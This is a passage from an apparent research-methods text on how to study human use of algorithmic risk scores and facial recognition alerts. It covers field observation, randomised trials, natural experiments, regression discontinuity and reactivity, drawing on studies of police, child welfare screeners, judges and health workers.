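An observer in a busy van can't write down everything, so it helps to choose one kind of event and note the same facts each time. For each alert, Fussey and Murray recorded the time, the software's similarity score, where officers made the decision, whether they tried to stop the person and what an identity check revealed. A good observer writes short notes on the spot, expands them while the memory is fresh, and keeps what people did separate from her guesses about why. She also plans to note anything unexpected, as Fussey and Murray did. Some of their most useful findings concern handheld devices that officers hardly used in the early trials.

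The software produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded four, for reasons such as officers not yet being in position, and checked their counts against those of the police's technical team.

| Trial | Alerts counted | Officers rejected the match | Person lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
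| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers tried to stop someone after 26 of the 42 alerts. They reached 22 people, and eight of them (36%) were the person on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray also report that 19% of all alerts (eight of 42) were verifiably correct. This is a minimum, because officers did not check anyone's identity after the 16 alerts they rejected or when they lost someone in the crowd. The selective labels problem therefore applies here too, although some of the rejected matches were plainly wrong, such as a man matched to a picture of a woman. One of the eight correct matches did not lead to a useful stop, because the watchlist was out of date and the person was no longer wanted.

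Officers made a stop after each of the first seven alerts in the table, and in six cases they stopped the wrong person. They first rejected a match in the third trial. They rejected many more after that, and Fussey and Murray describe the officers' growing confidence in their own judgement. The watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between trials, so practice may not be the only reason rejections increased.

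In every briefing, officers heard that an alert alone was not enough to establish someone's identity. In two briefings they also heard very strong claims about the technology, including that it was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Events in the van help explain why human review filtered out so few mistakes at first. At one Soho trial, an officer left to stop a man while the others were still comparing the pictures and starting to conclude that the ages did not match. An identity check then showed that the software had been right. A log would probably show an alert, a human review and a correct stop, even though the stop happened before the review had finished.

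Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene." Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deliberating, to avoid losing the person. Each time, an officer tried to make a stop, even when the control room eventually rejected the match. In one of the Romford trials, officers in the van adopted a rule of intervening whenever they disagreed.

By then, street officers had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. The police had intended the devices partly as a second check, but street officers never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone and often overruled decisions not to. At the last trial, they made the decisive choice at least five times, and were right twice and wrong three times. A second reviewer who can only add stops will not reduce the number of innocent people the police stop, but may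 catch wanted people the first reviewer missed.

These counts come from one system, with its threshold set at 0.55, over six days in 2018 and 2019. They are too few and too old to give a general error rate for police facial recognition. The problems with the order of decisions would matter even with a more accurate system, because the order determines whether anyone has a real chance to reject a wrong alert.

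### Official and actual use in courts and newsrooms

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and in 2015 began studying four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as modern and "data-driven", while many of the people under them found ways to limit the effect of algorithms on their work.

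In the newsrooms, the tools showed how many people were reading each article and for how long. Editors had them installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the figures for their own articles. Some writers never opened the program, and some avoided it on principle. One said that watching the numbers was stressful. Counting installations would therefore have overstated how many employees used the tools.

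In the courts Christin studied, many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores, and staff doubted the reliability of tools built by private companies. Researchers use the term "decoupling" for this kind of gap between an organisation's official procedures and its daily work. Esthappan counts Christin's study among several that found decoupling in courts.

The finding is more persuasive because it covers two very different professions, so a peculiarity of judges can't explain why journalists behaved similarly. But Stanford News gives examples without counts, so it is unclear how many judges ignored the tools or how often. Some of the evidence also comes from interviews. A former prosecutor told Christin that he or she would rather look at a defendant's actual behaviour, but that preference may not describe what happened in court.

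Douglas County's caseworkers behaved differently from the journalists and judges Christin studied. They opened the score when the rules required it, and Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance on principle. The researchers suggest that caseworkers, who tend to have less status than judges and stay in the job for a shorter time, may have been less inclined to see the tool as a threat to their authority. The recordings also date from the tool's first months, before staff had much experience of it. Yet the score rarely changed a decision there either, which an agency could easily overlook if it looked only for open resistance.

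### Hours, access and silence

The 207 referrals in Douglas County took 12 minutes each to discuss, or about 42 hours in total. Assistants had to transcribe and code all of it, and they identified two changed decisions. A log can cover every referral in a year with much less work, so observation makes most sense where researchers need to know how something happens and a few dozen cases are enough.

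The small number of sites is harder to remedy than the cost. Researchers can observe only where an organisation lets them in, and one that expects to look bad may refuse. London's police gave Fussey and Murray wide access and did not use their right to reply to the finished report. In Douglas County, the caseworkers knew about the camera, which may have affected what they said. The county's agreement with the researchers also forbids them to share the recordings and transcripts, and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends. The researchers have published their code and explained how they coded the meetings, but nobody else can listen to the recordings to judge whether a team sounded persuaded.

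Observations can also go out of date. Douglas County has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. In a video call, each person may be able to open the score privately before the discussion ends, and a recording would not show this.

Observation works best when people have to discuss their decisions. The caseworkers in Douglas County gave their reasons aloud because they needed to reach a consensus. A call screener who works alone may read a score, reconsider and close a report, and an observer would see only a pause. Even in a team, the most junior member may change her mind without saying so.

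Researchers can recover some of this by playing her a short part of the recording the same day and asking what she was thinking when the score appeared. She may still misjudge what influenced her, but she no longer has to remember what was on the screen or what she said.

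## Field trials and natural experiments

A recording can show a team changing its mind, but not what the team would have decided without the tool's output. To estimate that, researchers have to compare groups of similar cases decided with and without the output. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which cases get the output. In a natural experiment, they use an event they did not arrange, such as a software fault or a change in the law, that gave staff the output in some cases but not others.

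### Random display and silent running

In the simplest trial, software shows the score for a random half of cases and hides it for the rest. With enough cases, the two halves will be similar in all other respects, including those nobody recorded, so a clear difference in decisions can be attributed to showing the score.

The software should also calculate and save scores for the half of cases in which staff don't see them. Researchers can then check whether staff who saw the score investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones, even if staff investigated the same share of reports in both halves, such as 45%.

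An agency can also run a tool for a few months before anyone sees its scores, to measure how often staff would have agreed with it anyway. Engineers can compare the live scores with scores they calculate later from the same records, a check that might have caught the miscalculated scores in Allegheny County.

The agency then has to choose what to randomise. If it decides at random for each report whether to show the score, with even odds, staff have a seven in eight chance of seeing the score at least once for a family reported three times. After a year, there will be very few frequently reported families whose scores staff have never seen. Researchers can still compare individual decisions, but they no longer have the group they need to learn how children fare when the score stays hidden. The agency can preserve that group by randomising households and keeping each family in its assigned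 group.

The same staff usually handle both the cases where the score is visible and those where it is hidden. If they learn from the visible scores to judge families differently, they may do the same when the score is hidden, and the trial will understate the tool's effect.

### Intention to treat and the effect of opening a score

Staff won't open every score available to them. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between cases where a score was available and cases where none was, whether or not staff opened it.

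Suppose staff investigate 42% of reports when scores are available and 40% when they are hidden. The intention-to-treat effect is two percentage points. If staff open only 40% of the available scores, and availability affects decisions only through opening, those openings must account for the whole difference:

effect among opened cases = 2 / 0.40 = 5 percentage points

In 1,000 reports with an available score, staff make 20 extra investigations, all of them among the 400 reports whose scores they opened.

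The calculation fails if making the score available affects decisions even when screeners don't open it. A screener who knows that her manager can see the score might take more care without opening it herself. If this leads to six extra investigations among the 600 unopened reports, only 14 of the 20 extra investigations come from opening the score, and the effect among opened cases is 3.5 points.

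An agency that wants to know the tool's overall effect in its offices needs the two-point figure. The five-point figure applies to reports where staff chose to open the score. They may have opened it when they were undecided, so requiring everyone to open it would not necessarily move decisions by five points overall.

Low use also makes an effect much harder to detect. Researchers need about 9,500 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 42% at the usual threshold of statistical significance. If staff opened every score and the effect were five percentage points, about 1,500 per group would be enough.

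### Two trials in Colorado

Douglas County introduced its Decision Aide through a year-long trial in which it randomly gave some screening teams access to the score. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report the trial in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. Citing an earlier version of that paper, Grimon and Mills (2025) say in *Better Together?* that access slightly shortened discussions and changed investigation rates somewhat. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, call the tool's impact modest, which is consistent with the recorded meetings, in which only two teams changed their decisions.

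The trial could not establish whether the score made children safer, because the pandemic disrupted it and the county randomised teams by day, so a family could move between groups when someone reported the family again.

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in another Colorado county, one of the state's largest, from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomised households, identified by the mother, and kept each family in its original group if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. In both groups, a team member looked up the report in the tool and told the others what it showed, but in one group the screen showed no score. Both groups were therefore reminded of the tool, so the reminder alone is less likely to explain the results.

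Teams in this county saw the score after hearing the allegation but before making a decision, whereas Douglas County's teams saw it only after an initial decision. Showing the score earlier gave it more opportunity to influence the discussion, although no trial has compared the two orders directly. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it in their notes for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available.

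To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. They combined six measures into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and confirmed maltreatment.

Children assigned to a visible score had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than those assigned to a hidden score (p = 0.046). Dividing by the 73% rate of recorded use gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among children whose scores staff consulted. For 11% of the children in the visible-score group, staff tried to see the score but could not because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the hidden-score group, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

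Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so this result could be due to chance. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills reported a fall of 29%. The February 2026 version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool. This is reasonable if the overflow group received reports without regard to the random assignment.

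The harm index also deserves some caution. In September 2022, after the trial had ended, the researchers added the details of the hospital outcomes to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans. They had just received the guides to the hospital data and wanted to set out their main analyses in advance. They specified the six measures but not the index that combines them. All six moved in the same direction, which is reassuring, but none was statistically significant at the 5% level in the full sample.

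### Better outcomes without closer agreement

Showing staff the scores did not lead them to investigate more families overall or more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills found almost no relation between scores and investigation rates in either group. An evaluator who looked only at agreement between scores and decisions would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Children could still benefit, as a hypothetical example shows. In each group, a county receives 500 reports with high scores and 500 with low scores. In each set of 500, 50 children are in danger that an investigation would uncover.

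| | Score hidden | Score visible |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring reports investigated | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Low-scoring reports investigated | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Decisions that match the score | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Endangered children reached, high scores | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Endangered children reached, low scores | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The agreement rate is 50% in both columns, but teams that see the score reach 20 more children in danger. They use information that is not in the score to choose better among families with similar scores.

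Grimon and Mills tested for this by looking at children whose reports the teams closed without investigation. Random assignment made the groups with and without visible scores equally likely to suffer harm at the start. If children with closed reports later suffered less harm in the group with visible scores, the teams must have become better at recognising which reports they could safely close. These children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in that group, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Among children whom the teams sent for investigation, investigators found injuries in about 11% with the score and 6% without it. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably didn't prompt them to look harder.

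The teams' notes offer some evidence of how the score might have helped. Teams that could see the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody (by 4.1 percentage points) and to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (by 4.3 points). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's past, which left teams more time to consider whether something had changed. The difference in mentions of siblings or custody could be due to chance, and counting such common words is a crude way to measure attention.

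The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those with long discussions or notes that expressed uncertainty. Those discussions and notes came after the score became available, so the score could have affected which cases counted as complicated. The safest comparison uses recent hospital visits that might indicate maltreatment, because these took place before the report. The 16% of children with such visits accounted for almost all of the reduction in harm.

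If the score had this effect, forcing teams to investigate the highest-scoring families could make decisions worse. A high-scoring child may already have an open case, in which another investigation would add little. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score did better than an automatic rule would have, but this comparison relies on modelling, because the algorithm alone did not decide cases for any group of families.

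*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial in Northampton County in which scores did change decisions. The trial covered 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months, and supervisors received a score alongside the usual records for some cases. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, since a child in foster care also has less contact with the people who used to report the family. In the Colorado trial, the score had no clear effect on the number of later reports.

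A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge received a pretrial risk assessment. Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that providing it had little overall effect on bail decisions. Using data from the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the assessment's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. The trial involved only one judge. Randomising many cases gives a fair estimate of how the assessment affected that judge, but little evidence of how it would affect a colleague who trusts such tools more.

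### Morning and afternoon sessions

Researchers can't always persuade an agency to randomise. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western US county that used its tool only in morning sessions, which gave them a possible substitute for randomisation. The county introduced its score in December 2021, and their data cover about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, one for each child in each referral.

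Morning and afternoon teams may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool, so comparing their decisions after its introduction is not enough. A difference-in-differences design compares how much each group's decisions changed. Suppose morning teams investigated 45% of reports before the tool arrived and 46% afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 40% to 44%:

(46 − 45) − (44 − 40) = −3 percentage points

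The afternoon change is an estimate of how the morning rate would have changed without the score, so the score lowered the morning rate by an estimated three points. This holds only if the two rates would otherwise have followed parallel trends. If, for example, schools began to report more minor concerns and those reports mostly reached afternoon teams, the estimate would include the resulting change as if the score had caused it.

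Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive form of assessment. They did not investigate more high-risk referrals, and the effects weakened over time.

The paper presents these results as difference-in-differences estimates, but its discussion of limitations describes such an estimate as "impossible to implement". Because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not confidently separate morning from afternoon sessions before the tool was introduced. Afterwards, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 for both. Without figures from before the tool, nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed.

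The main regressions also use far fewer than 130,000 observations. One uses 6,845 to compare referrals by whether staff recorded using the score, and another uses 22,792 to compare them by whether the score was available. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the share of referrals that staff screened in, from the versions of these regressions with the most control variables.

| Risk category | Staff recorded using the score | Score was available |
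|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

Both columns suggest that staff investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families, though some estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Their estimates for high-risk families conflict. The right column is the better guide to the effect of offering the tool, because staff chose when to use it. A raw comparison would misleadingly suggest that the tool increased investigations, since staff screened in 46% of referrals when they recorded using the score and 39% of the others.

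The evidence for the claim about less intrusive assessments is weaker still. For very low-risk referrals, recorded use of the tool was associated with more formal investigations and fewer informal assessments, the opposite of the paper's summary. The study offers some evidence of a small reduction in low-risk investigations, but without good timestamps it could not provide the reliable estimate that its design otherwise would have.

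### Just above and just below a cut-off

Many tools use cut-offs to turn a continuous prediction into a category with its own label, colour or recommendation. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, as researchers could do with a bank's applicants in the SCHUFA case. A jump in approvals or refusals at the cut-off suggests that the label influenced decisions, whereas a smooth rise could reflect the facts behind the prediction.

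The cases on either side of the cut-off must be alike. If staff can change an answer and run the tool again, as police using VioGén can, they may move a case across the cut-off to get the result they want. Researchers can check for this by looking for a suspicious cluster of cases on one side. The estimate also applies only near the cut-off, so it can't show whether an extremely high score alarms staff.

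Haim and Vaithianathan used this method on the colours in their county's tool, from green for very low risk to red for very high. Most changes of colour had no visible effect. Moving from orange to red increased both the total number of investigations and the number of formal investigations, although the county had never told staff to investigate red cases. Moving from very low to low risk reduced investigations, which is hard to explain as a response to the colour. With four cut-offs and two outcomes, one or two odd results could easily arise by chance, so the effect of red also needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

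In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia using a cut-off, among other comparisons. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though youth raised the score. A judge may consider a 19-year-old less to blame while knowing that he is more likely to reoffend.

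### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that Allegheny County's live tool wrongly read some facts about families as zero. This fault created an experiment that no agency could ethically have planned. They recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen, which were usually still close to the correct ones.

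They first checked whether the tool had changed decisions, using 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports that staff had to investigate by law or that concerned families already under investigation. Staff screened in about 45% of the rest both before and after the tool came into use in August 2016, but afterwards their decisions followed the scores more closely. Some scores make a report a "mandatory" screen-in, which staff can close only with a supervisor's approval. Among reports whose correct score put them in this group, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

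A before-and-after comparison would also reflect any other changes at the time, though De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a new policy or a different mix of calls. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied the adoption of similar tools across more than a million investigations in 121 counties. Adoption reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among high-risk children. These county-level results combine the effect of the scores with the effect of any training or rules introduced alongside them.

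The faulty scores allow a more specific test, because staff who simply followed the displayed score would treat two reports the same way if both showed the same score.

| Reports in Allegheny County | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Flagged as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

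Staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and when the score was too low, investigators' later decisions supported the staff's judgment. Among the reports that staff screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with about 15% of the other families.

These results don't show that anyone noticed the errors, because the call and the county's databases still contained the correct information about each family. A screener who read that a father had been violent would have reason to investigate even if she didn't realise the tool had missed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners in this period had learned the job without a score. The county's junior screeners, who had learned it with one, followed the score more closely.

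To isolate the effect of the displayed score, researchers need to compare reports with the same correct score. Among reports that should have been mandatory, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that a falsely low score did little harm. But it is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, which the tool could hardly have caused if the displayed score made no difference. Very low scores may have appeared on too few of these reports to reveal a moderate effect, or staff may have become more attentive to family history in general.

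Staff overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones, but this is only partly reassuring because they still investigated 57% of the mistakenly flagged families. Some of these families may have needed a visit for reasons outside the score. Others may have been visited because closing the report required a supervisor's approval. The comparison does not separate the two groups.

### Effects that fade

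A trial that lasts a few months may overstate what a tool will do over several years. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the tool's effects in the county they studied weakened over time, even though staff recorded using the score more often. An agency that tracked only how often staff opened the score would have thought the tool was becoming more influential.

They suggest that staff had either learned to ignore the score or learned from it, or that its accuracy had declined. Good records of morning and afternoon sessions would help distinguish the first two explanations. If staff had learned from the score, their afternoon decisions, made while it was hidden, would gradually come to resemble those made with it. If they had begun to ignore it, their morning decisions would gradually return to the old pattern. The gap between sessions would disappear in both cases, but only staff who had learned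 from the score would still decide differently than they did before it was introduced. Grimon and Mills looked for a similar change in their trial. Harm fell by similar amounts in the first three quarters of the sample, which gives no sign of learning, but the estimates were imprecise.

The best-known example of a tool's effect fading comes from Kentucky. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the state's 2011 law requiring judges to consider a risk assessment. Judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, but pretrial releases rose only slightly, and judges returned to their earlier habits over time. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia also seemed to use the scores less over time.

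A statewide release rate can also hide differences between judges and between groups of defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of Kentucky by Albright, which found that racial differences in detention grew after judges began to receive the assessments. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

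Encouraging results for small groups need similar caution. In Grimon and Mills's trial, staff who could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The gap almost disappeared when staff could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. A larger trial might find a much smaller change.

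### How the same effect can arise in different ways

Even a perfect trial would show only that giving staff the output changed their decisions, not why. If a score leads teams to investigate two more families in every hundred, they may have looked again at the family's history, deferred to the score, or worried about having to defend closing a report with a high score. The two-point effect would be the same in each case, but the agency should respond differently, since only looking again at the history is likely to help staff notice when the score is wrong.

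Grimon and Mills's trial compared a visible score with no score, so it can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of summarising the family's past. A trial could test this by adding a third group in which teams see a short written history but no score. If teams chose as well with the history as with the score, the number itself would have added little.

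## How observation changes the behaviour observed

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being observed, recorded or questioned. For example, a caseworker who knows that researchers will review a recording of her meeting may open a score she would otherwise skip. Reactivity is often called the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a telephone factory near Chicago between 1924 and 1933, in which output rose among workers whom managers supervised closely for the research.

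Reactivity has several sources. An observer or a camera can make people self-conscious even if nothing depends on what they do. Accountability can also change behaviour, because people expect someone to judge their work and perhaps reward or punish it. A manager's monthly review of overrides holds staff to account even if the manager never watches them work. A question can change behaviour by drawing attention to what it asks about. If a survey asks a screener whether she reads the family's history before the score, she may start doing so. Finally, the measurement may alter the task. A screener who has to enter a first decision before the score appears is doing a slightly different job, even if nobody looks at her entries.

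A researcher who hides the observer removes only the self-consciousness. The extra box on the screen will still affect the screener's decisions.

### Nineteen studies of the Hawthorne effect

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to detect or measure the effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of an effect, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to tell.

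The pooled odds ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.15) in the six studies that tested the effect of answering questions, and 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) in the eight that tested the effect of being observed or knowing about the study. For something staff normally do in 50% of cases, these ratios correspond to rates of about 52% and 55%.

These averages combine very different situations, such as voters interviewed before an election and health workers who knew they were being watched. McCambridge and colleagues call their review a comparison of "apples and oranges" and doubt that a single Hawthorne effect exists. Among health professionals, the size of the effect seemed to depend on what they were doing, and the three studies with control groups found no effect. A researcher therefore can't use the review's figure of 1.21 to correct observations of caseworkers. McCambridge and colleagues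 also note that researchers most often mention the Hawthorne effect after the fact, to explain disappointing results.

### Nurses, physicians and hidden observers

Hospitals have measured reactivity in hand hygiene by comparing what open and hidden observers see. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a 15-month comparison at a large teaching hospital in Taiwan. There, 38 staff members, mostly nurses, observed openly, and 93 students, mostly in medicine, observed secretly during their training on the wards. Wu and colleagues matched 3,047 pairs of open and hidden observations by occupation, department, place and time of day.

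| | Cleaned hands, open observation | Cleaned hands, hidden observation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Wards | 78.1% | 50.3% | 27.8 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

Nurses cleaned their hands far more reliably than physicians under open observation, but under hidden observation physicians were three points ahead, a difference small enough to be chance. An infection control team that relied on open observation would have sent only the physicians for training.

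Subtracting the average effect does not solve this problem, because the correction would work only if both groups reacted equally to the observer. Taking 23.6 points from both figures from open observation gives 60.6% for nurses and 44.3% for physicians, so the nurses still lead by 16 points. A study of risk scores would face the same problem if new screeners, anxious to keep their jobs, changed their behaviour more than senior colleagues did.

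Differences between the two sets of observers may explain some of the gap. The students had to remember what they saw and write it down later, so they may have forgotten some instances of handwashing. Nurses may also have been generous to fellow nurses, which would exaggerate the nurses' reaction in particular. But both sets of observers had almost the same training and passed the same tests. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kovacs-Litman and colleagues, which found a gap of 41 points for nurses and 19 for physicians.

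### Actors and exit interviews

Researchers can learn how health workers behave without an observer by sending standardised patients, trained actors who present a prepared case. Aujla and colleagues describe a study of children's care in Benin in which quality scores were a median of 16.4 percentage points higher under direct observation than with standardised patients. On individual measures, scores under observation ranged from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher. The observers and the actors attended different consultations, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

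Leonard and Masatu (2006) asked patients leaving Tanzanian clinics what the clinician had done. Quality of care rose by 13 percentage points from just over 50% when the research team arrived to watch, then returned to its earlier level after 10 to 15 observed consultations. In Ethiopia, Miller and colleagues (2015) compared the records of children whose consultations they had observed with those of other children, and judged the effect of observation negligible. However, the records often listed tasks that workers had not done, which could have hidden a difference.

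Researchers can also change staff behaviour from outside the building. Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, studied 18 Tanzanian health facilities where an interviewer questioned departing patients on two randomly chosen days a week. Staff knew when the interviewer was there. They recorded consultations in their usual register every day, so the researchers could compare 9,745 consultations on interview days with 9,834 on other days.

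Staff recorded a malaria test result for 20.6% of patients on interview days and 18.4% on other days (adjusted odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.26). On interview days they were somewhat less likely to prescribe malaria drugs, both to patients with a negative test and to patients with no recorded test. All three differences were in the direction of better practice, but any of them could be due to chance.

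The effect on record-keeping was clearer. Staff recorded about two more consultations per day when the interviewer was present, but they left out the patient's village more often. If they recorded visits they would normally have skipped, the registers from days with and without the interviewer cover somewhat different patients, which makes the comparison of malaria care less certain. Leurent and colleagues had also told staff of their plan to photograph the registers and extract the test results. Staff were under some scrutiny every day, so the study measured only the additional effect of the interviewer's presence.

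### Accountability and automation bias

Accountability can affect whether people check an automated tool's output, as well as how hard they work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task used to study failures to check. Eighty students tracked a moving target while monitoring gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

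The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the other instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (88.7 compared with 83.7), because its other announcements were useful.

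Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also found less of this bias among people who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy. If an observer makes caseworkers feel accountable in this way, they may check scores more carefully than usual, and the study would then underestimate how often they normally accept wrong scores.

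The effect is less certain among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance. Professional pilots may already feel responsible enough that an experimenter's instructions add little. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did better, but careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable.

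Later results are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, telling users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. The results may differ because a reminder of responsibility is weaker than an expectation that someone will examine the decision.

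### When reliance itself is visible

Accountability can also make people reject good advice. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorise images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's rating helped determine who would be invited back at double the pay.

All the workers knew that the evaluator would see their accuracy. Some, chosen at random, also knew that the evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when reliance was private, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

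The workers feared that frequent switching would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. This fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked workers to evaluate each other, accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did. Yet the evaluators' pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. A companion online experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), removed the monetary consequences of being seen to rely on AI, but participants still followed the advice less when others could see their reliance on it.

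Pressure in an agency can also make staff follow a tool against their own judgement, as it did with some of Allegheny County's staff. An observer who records how often people follow a tool could therefore raise the agreement rate in one office and lower it in another, depending on which choice staff think will look bad. Researchers should ask staff what they believe managers want before guessing the direction of the bias.

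### Override reasons and first judgements

If staff must fill in a form giving their reasons only when they override a tool, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose a screener disagrees with the tool on 15 of 100 reports, strongly on ten and mildly on five. Without the form, she would override the tool on all 15, but with it she overrides only the ten and goes along with the tool on the other five. The agreement rate rises from 85% to 90%, although her opinion of the tool has not changed. If she was right about four of the five mild cases, the form has caused four wrong decisions and prevented one.

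An agency could ask staff to give reasons for a random tenth of all decisions, instead of only for overrides. Overriding the tool would then take no more work than agreeing with it, and the agency would also learn why staff agree. This would miss the reasons for most overrides, so an agency that needs a complete record for legal purposes would still have to collect the rest.

Asking people for reasons can also make them think harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, habitual judgements so that people reason more carefully. These interventions come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. With AI tools, they include asking people to consider alternatives or explain why they accept or reject a recommendation.

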